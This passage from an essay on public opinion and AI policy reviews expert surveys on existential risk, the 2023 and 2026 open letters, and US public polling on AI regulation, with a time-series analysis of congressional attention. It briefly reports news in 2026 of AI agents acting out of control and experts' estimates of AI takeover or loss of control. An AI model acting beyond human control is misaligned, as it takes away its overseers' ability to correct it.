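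A poll showing that most people want a particular AI rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule will pass. It may still be a reason to think the rule is more likely to pass than an unpopular alternative.

### Whose preferences count

Gilens also asked whether government responds more to the rich than to the poor. He estimated support for each of the 754 proposals among people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of income. The two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.84, which made their influence difficult to separate. When he used both groups' support together to predict policy, support from the poor appeared to make a proposal less likely to pass. Gilens considered this implausible and suspected that correlated errors in the two estimates had distorted the result.

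This problem affects any attempt to separate the influence of groups that usually agree, including Gilens and Page's later study, which concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. The other evidence is mixed. Larry Bartels found that United States senators' votes followed the opinions of high-income constituents much more closely than those of poorer ones. In contrast, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that policy in the United States and Canada responds to different groups to "roughly the same degree" (quoted in Barberá, Casas and colleagues, *Who Leads?*, 2019).

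These findings may be less contradictory than they look, since policy can match both groups' wishes equally well even when only the rich have any influence. The disagreement between the findings matters most where the groups' preferences differ. They might differ over a rule that protects low-paid workers from automation but reduces returns for shareholders in AI companies.

A match between policy and either group's opinions also does not show who influenced whom, as Gilens acknowledged. He still thought that much of the influence ran from the public to its leaders. In 1985 only 35% of Americans could name both of their senators, so when a state's voters and senators agree, it is unlikely to be because the senators persuaded the voters. This argument is weaker for presidents, whose positions many more people know, and for a technology company whose product millions of people use.

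### Following and leading in Congress

Barberá and colleagues addressed the timing problem by measuring attention every day. They collected 651,116 tweets by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014, and millions more from random American users, people who followed major news outlets, supporters of each party, and the media. They used software to sort the tweets into topics and kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and student debt. They ran a vector autoregression with seven days of past values for each group. This method extends the Granger equations to several series at once.

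Barberá and colleagues found that members of Congress both led and followed the public's attention to issues, but followed more than they led. When a party's supporters devoted an extra 10 percentage points of their attention to an issue for one day, that party's members in Congress raised their own attention to it by a total of about 3 points over the next 15 days. A similar increase among the general public produced a weaker response of 1.5 to 2 points, and was unlikely to happen because most people rarely discussed politics. A similar increase in Congress predicted a rise of only about 1 point among Republican supporters. Increases in media attention also predicted increases in Congress's attention.

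These results give some support to the view that changes in belief come first, at least among committed partisans. But *Who Leads?* calls its analysis descriptive, because unmeasured events could produce the same pattern. After a mass shooting, for example, party supporters might post within minutes, while a congressional office might take until the next morning to agree on a statement. Posting about an issue is also much easier than legislating on it.

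The pattern may not hold elsewhere either. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* applied the same kind of model to parties, politicians and traditional media in 2018 and 2019, and found that overall none of them led the others more than it followed them. That study covered only four issues and did not measure the public's own posts, so it does not directly contradict the findings on Congress, but it suggests that who leads depends on which groups are compared and where.

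### What to expect for a new, technical issue

When governments began to regulate AI safety, it was a new and technical subject that few voters were thinking about. Policy tends to respond least to public opinion on such issues, so voters' views should have had little effect on the details of early AI policy, such as which models it covered or which tests it required. Quirk and Hinchliffe (1998) describe a similar historical pattern, in which American elites have often responded to broad public concerns but have usually chosen the specific direction of policy themselves.

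Experts should have more influence on technical subjects, because people who know little about them have good reason to rely on specialists. Expert warnings could therefore change public opinion and officials' plans at about the same time, as Haas allowed.

The policy responsiveness that Caughey and Warshaw measured builds up over many years, but the White House announced its voluntary commitments less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. If public opinion contributed to the commitments, officials were probably anticipating what voters would want or reacting to a sudden surge of attention.

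Because party supporters matter in Congress, an issue that worries people in both parties but is a priority for neither party's most active supporters may get less attention from legislators than one would expect from its poll numbers. If AI became a major election issue, legislators would have more reason to follow large and lasting changes in opinion, though specialists and lobbyists could still write most of a bill's provisions.

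## Surveys and public statements of AI experts

AI researchers know the technology best, so they could plausibly have seen danger in it before voters and officials did. One research group has asked them nearly identical questions since 2016, which makes it possible to compare their private views with their later public statements.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2016 and 2022 the group wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and emailed about 20,000 authors, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

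The longest-running survey question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In another question, they estimate when such machines will become feasible. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare the answers over time in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

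| Wave | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | Year by which such machines have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 20% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 10% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 10% | 2047 |

The published survey series appears to end in October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran a fourth wave in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its measure of what researchers think.

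The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change in seven years. But a median can stay the same while opinions change, because it depends only on the middle answer and people often express a small probability as a round number such as 5%. For example, if five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 42%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If the two highest answers fall to 12% and 25%, the median is still 5% but the mean falls to 9%.

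The surveyed researchers were, if anything, slightly less inclined to expect catastrophe after a year that included the release of ChatGPT and two famous open letters about AI. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Even that small fall may not be real. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If people who found the questions far-fetched were more likely to give up in 2022, the 2022 mean was too high. The survey also draws a new sample each time, so it cannot show whether any particular researcher changed their mind.

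Expectations about timing changed much more. The date at which respondents gave human-level machines a 50% chance moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. The date depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. But even 34 years was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of about 37, so wording alone does not explain the shift.

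Researchers could expect these machines much sooner without raising their estimate of the danger, because the question about outcomes is conditional on the machines existing and has no deadline. For example, a researcher might think there is a 5% chance that such machines would cause a catastrophe soon after arriving. If she gives them a 40% chance of arriving by 2047, her chance of a catastrophe by then is 2%. If she raises the 40% to 60%, it becomes 3%, but her answer to the survey is still 5%. A danger that seems closer may also matter more to her, and the question would not measure that change in salience.

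Researchers' support for prioritizing AI safety research also rose, mostly before ChatGPT. In 2016, 49% thought society should give this research a higher priority. The share was 68% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise is about twice the margin of error. This is the best evidence in the series that experts changed their views before governments acted. The evidence is limited because the series has no survey between 2016 and 2022, and because wanting more safety research is different from wanting regulation.

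### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom. Some also required respondents to assume that machines that outperform humans at everything will eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

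Grace and her colleagues tested the effect of wording by asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in three ways. The median was 5% for the general version, 10% for a version about humans losing control of AI, and 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years. The answers were fairly stable across the three versions, but all of them mentioned extinction and respondents had to give a number, so the test doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection.

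A more worrying result comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses. When they gave members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI as "1 in X", the estimates were nearly a million times lower than when they asked in the usual way. Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would presumably have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether AI researchers would still answer 5% after seeing the same examples.

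Critics also suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to respond. Grace answers that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50, and that almost everyone who began the 2023 survey finished it. Her most convincing check leaves out everyone who had thought more than a little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The rest still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, so committed campaigners can't have produced that figure.

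Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation to take the survey and guessed that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But AI Impacts found that 59% of the highly cited authors who replied gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% among all respondents. Mitchell also pointed out that the survey leaves out AI ethics conferences, whose authors might answer differently.

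These objections weaken the 5% figure more than they weaken the trend. Leading questions that double everyone's answers would do so in every wave, so a real rise in alarm would still appear as a rise. The trend would mislead only if the bias changed between waves. For example, publicity might have deterred more sceptics from responding in 2023 than in 2022, but that would have raised the 2023 figures, which did not rise.

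### Newer surveys of researchers and forecasters

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and had them answer in their own words rather than give probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. The response rate was low, at 7.6% counting everyone who started the questionnaire and about 4% counting only the 4,260 responses analysed.

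O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the focus on long-term risk, and criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. AI Impacts measured belief, while O'Donovan and colleagues measured something closer to salience. If few researchers put catastrophe first, the profession as a whole is unlikely to have pressed governments to act on it. Any pressure probably came from a smaller group, which would fit Haas's theory of epistemic communities.

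Experts' estimates also depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. An expert who saw rapid progress could therefore raise her estimate fivefold without changing her mind about how dangerous any given system would be. In that case, AI progress would have changed her belief, and it might have changed policy independently of that belief.

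Whether experts or the public look more worried about AI depends on whether the question is about the overall balance of risks and benefits or about a disaster. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. But the median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, while the public's median was 35%.

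Three surveys provide weak evidence that more researchers now want AI development to slow down. The figures rise over time, but each survey put a different question to different people. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

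### What experts said in public

The open letters of 2023 attracted far more attention than any survey. On 22 March the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, signed it, as did the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and, eventually, more than 30,000 others.

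On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the March letter. The statement included no specific policy proposal, which probably made it easier for people with very different interests to sign.

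In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone can understand or control. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such development, but it does not ask for a slowdown itself. The website listed 1,171 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The day after publication, Nolan (2026) gave a slightly higher total in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

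Signing such a letter with the head of one's company carries much less risk than speaking out alone. It may also suit the company, since a slowdown that binds every competitor harms each of them less than stopping alone. Some people went further that autumn. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low.

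In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He had already published an estimate of 22% for the chance of an AI takeover in April 2023, but without so short a timeframe. His 2026 warning was new mainly in how soon he thought it might happen.

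### Speaking out or changing their minds

The surveys and letters together suggest that experts' public statements about AI risk changed much more in 2023 than their private views did. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and both letters, nearly half of the surveyed researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Few people outside the field knew this. Grace notes that people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

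A more recent example is the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which leads with the view of Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, that there is at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Nanda called this chance "ridiculously high". But in 2023, 47% of the researchers who answered the general extinction question had already put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment above 10%. Nanda's view was news because he worked for a leading company and stated it openly under his own name.

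People may also sign a letter to change what others know. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Someone can sign for that reason without having changed their own beliefs. But other signers described being surprised. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI systems.

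Experts' expectations about when human-level AI will arrive changed a great deal in 2023, so they did not merely start voicing views they already held. Believing that human-level AI is decades closer could be reason enough to sign a letter. The surveys are also hard to compare with the letters, because the surveys are anonymous and the letters are signed. Nobody has published the private estimates of the same people before and after they signed.

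Hinton and Bengio are the best-known cases of experts who changed their minds. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views. Bengio told a Senate hearing that July that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades. Like the survey respondents, both men came to expect powerful AI sooner, but they also became much more alarmed about it, which the average respondent did not.

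Hinton changed his mind about AI risk before he first signed a public statement on it. He did not sign the March letter because he was still at Google, and he signed the extinction statement in May, after he had left.

If a few famous researchers mattered most, we would expect surveys to stay flat, because two people changing their minds cannot move the median of thousands. Not all the famous researchers changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, signed neither letter and dismissed fears of extinction. But Page, Shapiro and Dempsey's study of television news suggests why a few who did could matter. Experts who appeared in the news seemed to shift public opinion, and they need not have been typical of their profession.

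Experts' estimate of the risk was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, so it cannot by itself explain why governments acted in 2023 and not in 2016. Hinton and Bengio's change of mind could help explain the timing, because both had spoken publicly before the White House announced the companies' commitments in July 2023. But they changed their minds after ChatGPT came out, so officials may have been reacting to ChatGPT itself. If Hinton and Bengio had an influence of their own, officials who heard from them should have taken extinction more seriously than officials who had seen the same technology but had not heard from them.

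## Surveys of the public about AI

Pollsters survey the public about AI far more often than anyone surveys researchers, but they rarely repeat a question. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, yet still listed a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's critical gaps. The best evidence on timing therefore comes from the few questions that pollsters have repeated with the same wording.

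### A jump in concern, then a plateau

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
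| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, so only the last five readings use the same wording. If that difference mattered little, concern hardly changed between a year before ChatGPT's release and two weeks after it. Most of the rise in concern came in the following months, as more people tried chatbots and the open letters reached the news. That fits Page, Shapiro and Dempsey's finding that events change opinion mainly through what people say about them, though it could also be that the public simply took a while to notice.

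Since August 2023 the series has been flat. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the movements between 50% and 52% are probably noise. The jump came before President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the EU's political agreement that December. But concern that has stayed level for three years can't explain when governments acted during those years.

Public concern about AI could have had a slow effect on policy, like the one Caughey and Warshaw found in American states. At the federal level, however, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, when about half the country was more concerned than excited about AI, so widespread concern was not enough to protect the existing rules.

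The plateau also hides large changes within age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The rise came after 2024, when the share was 39%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell from 59% to 47% between 2023 and 2026. A politician with mostly young voters would have seen concern grow quickly after 2024, while the national figure hardly changed.

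A Swiss study suggests that the 2023 jump also happened outside the United States. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked the same questions of 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They gave everyone the same definition of AI and asked how acceptable its use would be in seven decision-making scenarios. The share of answers calling it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share preferring that humans decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell clearly in four of the seven scenarios.

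The first Swiss survey ended more than nine months before ChatGPT came out, so it is a cleaner baseline than Pew's December 2022 survey. But Swiss news coverage of AI tripled over the period Baumann and colleagues examined, and members of parliament raised the subject much more often. The two Swiss surveys are too far apart in time to show whether the public or parliament changed first.

### Fear that fell and rose again

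Other series have been less steady than Pew's. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. The share fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it reached 47%, up from 30% in 2023.

Fear of extinction followed a similar path. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. More of them were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction. The share concerned about AI fell to 36% in a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025).

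The ten-point fall is much too large to be sampling error, given the size of the first survey. The rise in the spring of 2025 is less certain, because the June survey had only 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about four points. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* also reports a rise in concern among liberals in a later wave, from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

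People can evidently stay uneasy about AI in their daily lives while their fear of disaster falls and rises again. That fear fell between 2023 and late 2024, and the federal government then loosened its AI rules. The change of president is a simpler explanation for the looser rules than a calmer public.

A 2023 supplement to the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey provides a check on how precise these figures are. It asked about the same possibility in the same words as YouGov and found that 52% of Americans were concerned, compared with YouGov's 46%. Two pollsters can therefore differ in the same year by as much as YouGov's own figure rose between March and June 2025.

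The AIMS supplement also found that 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause in AI development and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. But survey respondents tend to agree with whatever position they are asked about. When asked whether they supported regulation that slows AI development, 71% said yes, and when asked whether they opposed it, 37% said yes. These figures add up to 108%, so the wording must have changed some answers.

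### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 several AI researchers and executives gave prominent warnings about the technology, and a wave of polls followed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The others include the September edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters described in International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

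| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is American AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
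| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October | Are the Trump administration and Congress taking AI risks seriously? | 57% say the administration is not doing so enough or at all, 54% say this of Congress |
| Navigator Research | Early October | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

Few of these questions have earlier results for comparison. Support for more regulation in Navigator's polling was six points lower in December 2025. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 57% of voters opposed letting the government use AI to choose military targets, up from 49% in August 2025, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026. On this question,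 opinion became more negative before the autumn's warnings but not after them.

Among people who gave a definite answer, the share who thought AI development was too fast was about 60% in the 2023 AIMS survey and 66% in the AP-NORC poll. The raw shares, 49% and 64%, are further apart because 19% of AIMS respondents were uncertain, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. The difference in how many people were undecided accounts for more than half of the apparent 15-point rise.

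Questions about regulation vary even more. In March 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that ended the same month and offered three answers, 65% chose "too little" regulation. In an early June poll by The Center Square, a news service, 45% of registered voters chose "too little". Because the questions differed, the drop from 74% to 45% is not good evidence that demand for regulation fell over those three months.

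Measured fear of extinction depends just as heavily on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Both results can be right, because people can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely.

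### Why broad support produces little pressure

Jain's poll also shows that belief in a danger can have little effect on political priorities. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% thought it likely and included AI. So roughly one in 14 voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, barely more than the proportion among other voters.

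Salience is harder to measure than concern, because almost any serious problem sounds important when a pollster mentions it alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May 2026 in which 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. In September, nearly two-thirds of voters told CNN that AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress, according to *AI ANXIETY* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). Questions that make people choose between issues are closer to the choice a voter faces at an election, and they produce much lower figures.

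By that stricter measure, AI's importance grew quickly in 2026. Navigator asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI, compared with 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. The faster rise after August coincided with the September warnings and with news of AI agents acting out of control, so it could be a response to the events, to the people who described them, or to both. By early October, AI was level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose the cost of living.

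Suppose 66 of a legislator's 100 voters want more AI regulation, but only six of them care enough to base their vote on it, and four of those six already support her opponent. If she ignores the issue, she loses at most two votes. A company that opposes the regulation might offer her campaign donations worth more to her than those two votes.

Voters who care about AI also have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When a Fox News (2026) poll in April required voters to choose a party, the Democrats led by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. If both parties promise safeguards and neither has a reputation for delivering them, even very worried voters may choose between them for other reasons.

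People who agree on more regulation may also disagree about who should carry it out. When Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, men and older voters leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters preferred that the industry monitor itself. A bill has to name a regulator, so it will usually have less support than the general idea of regulation.

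Public opinion can still matter when salience is low, because although politicians can ignore a majority, little stops them from siding with it when they have another reason to. If salience turns concern into pressure, that pressure should have been weak for most of the period since 2023 and much stronger from September 2026.

### Whether looser rules raised demand

The revocation of Biden's order lets us test the thermostatic model, in which people want more regulation when government supplies less. The polls appear to support the model. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Navigator's six-point rise came between December 2025 and October 2026.

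Neither series began before the rules changed. Quinnipiac first asked its question almost three months after Biden's order was revoked. If Americans reacted to the revocation as quickly as Wlezien found they reacted to defence budgets, Quinnipiac's first result of 69% already included that reaction, and something else caused the later rise.

An older poll can't fill the gap. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% of respondents chose "not far enough" on AI regulation and 21% chose "too far". Different questions could explain the 11-point rise from 58% to Quinnipiac's 69%, even though it resembles the jump that the model predicts. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough, and the spread among the 2026 polls shows that changing the question can easily produce a difference that large.

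Growing fear of AI explains the later rise in demand for regulation at least as well as the thermostat model does, because it would raise the amount of regulation people ideally want. Between Quinnipiac's two surveys, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, and the share expecting it to reduce job opportunities rose by 14, from 56% to 70%. Demand for regulation rose by only five points.

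The breakdown of the five-point rise also does not help the theory. The share who thought the government was doing enough fell by only two points, from 15% to 13%, and the other three points came from a fall in the share who gave no opinion. Some of the change may therefore reflect people forming a view on AI regulation for the first time. The 69% starting point also left limited room for a larger rise.

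Partisanship could also have contributed. Democrats may trust a Republican administration less to control a dangerous technology, whatever rules it adopts or repeals. That would help explain why fear of extinction has risen so much among liberals since 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives. But partisanship can't be the full explanation, because 61% of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll supported stricter regulation under a president of their own party.

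Opinion in other countries offers a rough comparison, since Trump's decision did not change those countries' own rules. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain too, after a week of prominent warnings. People who worry about AI do not necessarily want it regulated, but the British trend suggests that Americans would probably have become more anxious about AI even if Biden's order had stayed in force. To separate a thermostatic response to policy from that wider anxiety, pollsters would need to ask Americans and Britons the same question about regulation shortly before and after an American decision that received heavy news coverage.

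## What policymakers believed and discussed

Public worry about AI can change policy only if officials notice it or come to share it, or if voters replace their representatives. Officials are harder to study than the public because few of them answer surveys and they usually speak in public with an audience in mind. Researchers have inferred officials' views from social media posts, small surveys, transcripts of debates and counts of bills.

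### Congress and the public on Twitter

The most direct test of whose attention shifts first covers 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff counted each group's tweets or articles per week and tested whether one group's attention rose when another's did.

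Some of these series grew over time, which can create false connections of the kind that Yule described. Schiff allowed for this with an ARIMA model, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. In its simplest form here, it is:

Cₜ = β₀ + β₁Xₜ + εₜ

εₜ = εₜ₋₁ + uₜ + θuₜ₋₁

*C* is the number of AI tweets from Congress in week *t*, *X* is the number from the public, and *u* is a random shock. The second line models the part of *C* that the public's tweets don't explain. This part starts from its level in the previous week, so the model in effect compares weekly changes, and θ lets part of one week's shock carry over into the next. β₁ is the number of extra congressional tweets associated with each extra public tweet in the same week.

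When public attention was one standard deviation higher, Congress posted 22.4% more about AI than its weekly average, or one or two extra tweets from all of Congress. A similar rise in Congress's attention was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. Schiff also sorted the tweets by subject using lists of keywords.

| Subject of the tweets | Rise in Congress's attention when public attention rose | Clearly different from zero? |
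|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation and the economy | 20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics, including safety and harm | 13.1% | No |
| Competition with other countries | 3.7% | No |

Ethics is the category closest to AI risk, so the lack of a clear effect on ethics tweets matters most. But members of Congress wrote so few of these tweets that the estimate is compatible with effects from a 5% fall to a 31% rise.

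Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that were about ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. So something other than these Twitter users probably drew Congress's attention to the harms of AI.

### Why the order is still unclear

The model compares tweets from the same week, so the gap between 22.4% and 2.4% doesn't show that the public led and Congress followed. The correlation between two series is the same whichever one a researcher treats as the cause, but the percentages can still differ if one series varies more than the other.

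Suppose the correlation between public and congressional attention is 0.25, and the weekly count typically varies by 90% of its average for Congress and 10% for the public. A typical rise in public attention would then accompany a 22.5% rise in Congress's attention (0.25 × 90%), while a typical rise in Congress's attention would accompany a 2.5% rise in the public's (0.25 × 10%). These invented numbers nearly reproduce Schiff's results, even though neither side leads the other in this example. Schiff's two estimates were also about equally significant, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.002, as one would expect if both came from a single correlation.

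Schiff also ran a vector autoregression, the method that Barberá and colleagues used, with two weeks of past values for attention from the public, Congress and the New York Times. The public's attention accounted for 9 to 10% of the variance in Congress's attention, and the newspaper's for 4 to 5%. Congress and the newspaper together accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variance in the public's attention.

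This looks like better evidence of which came first, because the predictors come from earlier weeks, but part of the 9 to 10% may not come from earlier tweets. The usual way of dividing up the variance assigns any same-week movement to whichever series the researcher lists first. In Schiff's own checks, the effect also shrank and lost statistical significance when the ARIMA models used only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier.

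Weekly totals can't show whether members of Congress or technology enthusiasts discussed AI first if both did so in the same week. If a senator announced an AI bill on Monday and enthusiasts discussed it on Tuesday, the totals would be the same as if the enthusiasts had spoken first. Daily counts might distinguish the two cases, but members of Congress posted fewer than ten tweets about AI a week, too few for a useful daily series.

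A news story could also have prompted both groups. Schiff thinks this is less likely to explain much, because the relationship looks so one-sided and because the public and Congress probably learn about AI mainly from the media and from each other. But the one-sidedness is weak support for that view if it mostly reflects how much each series varies.

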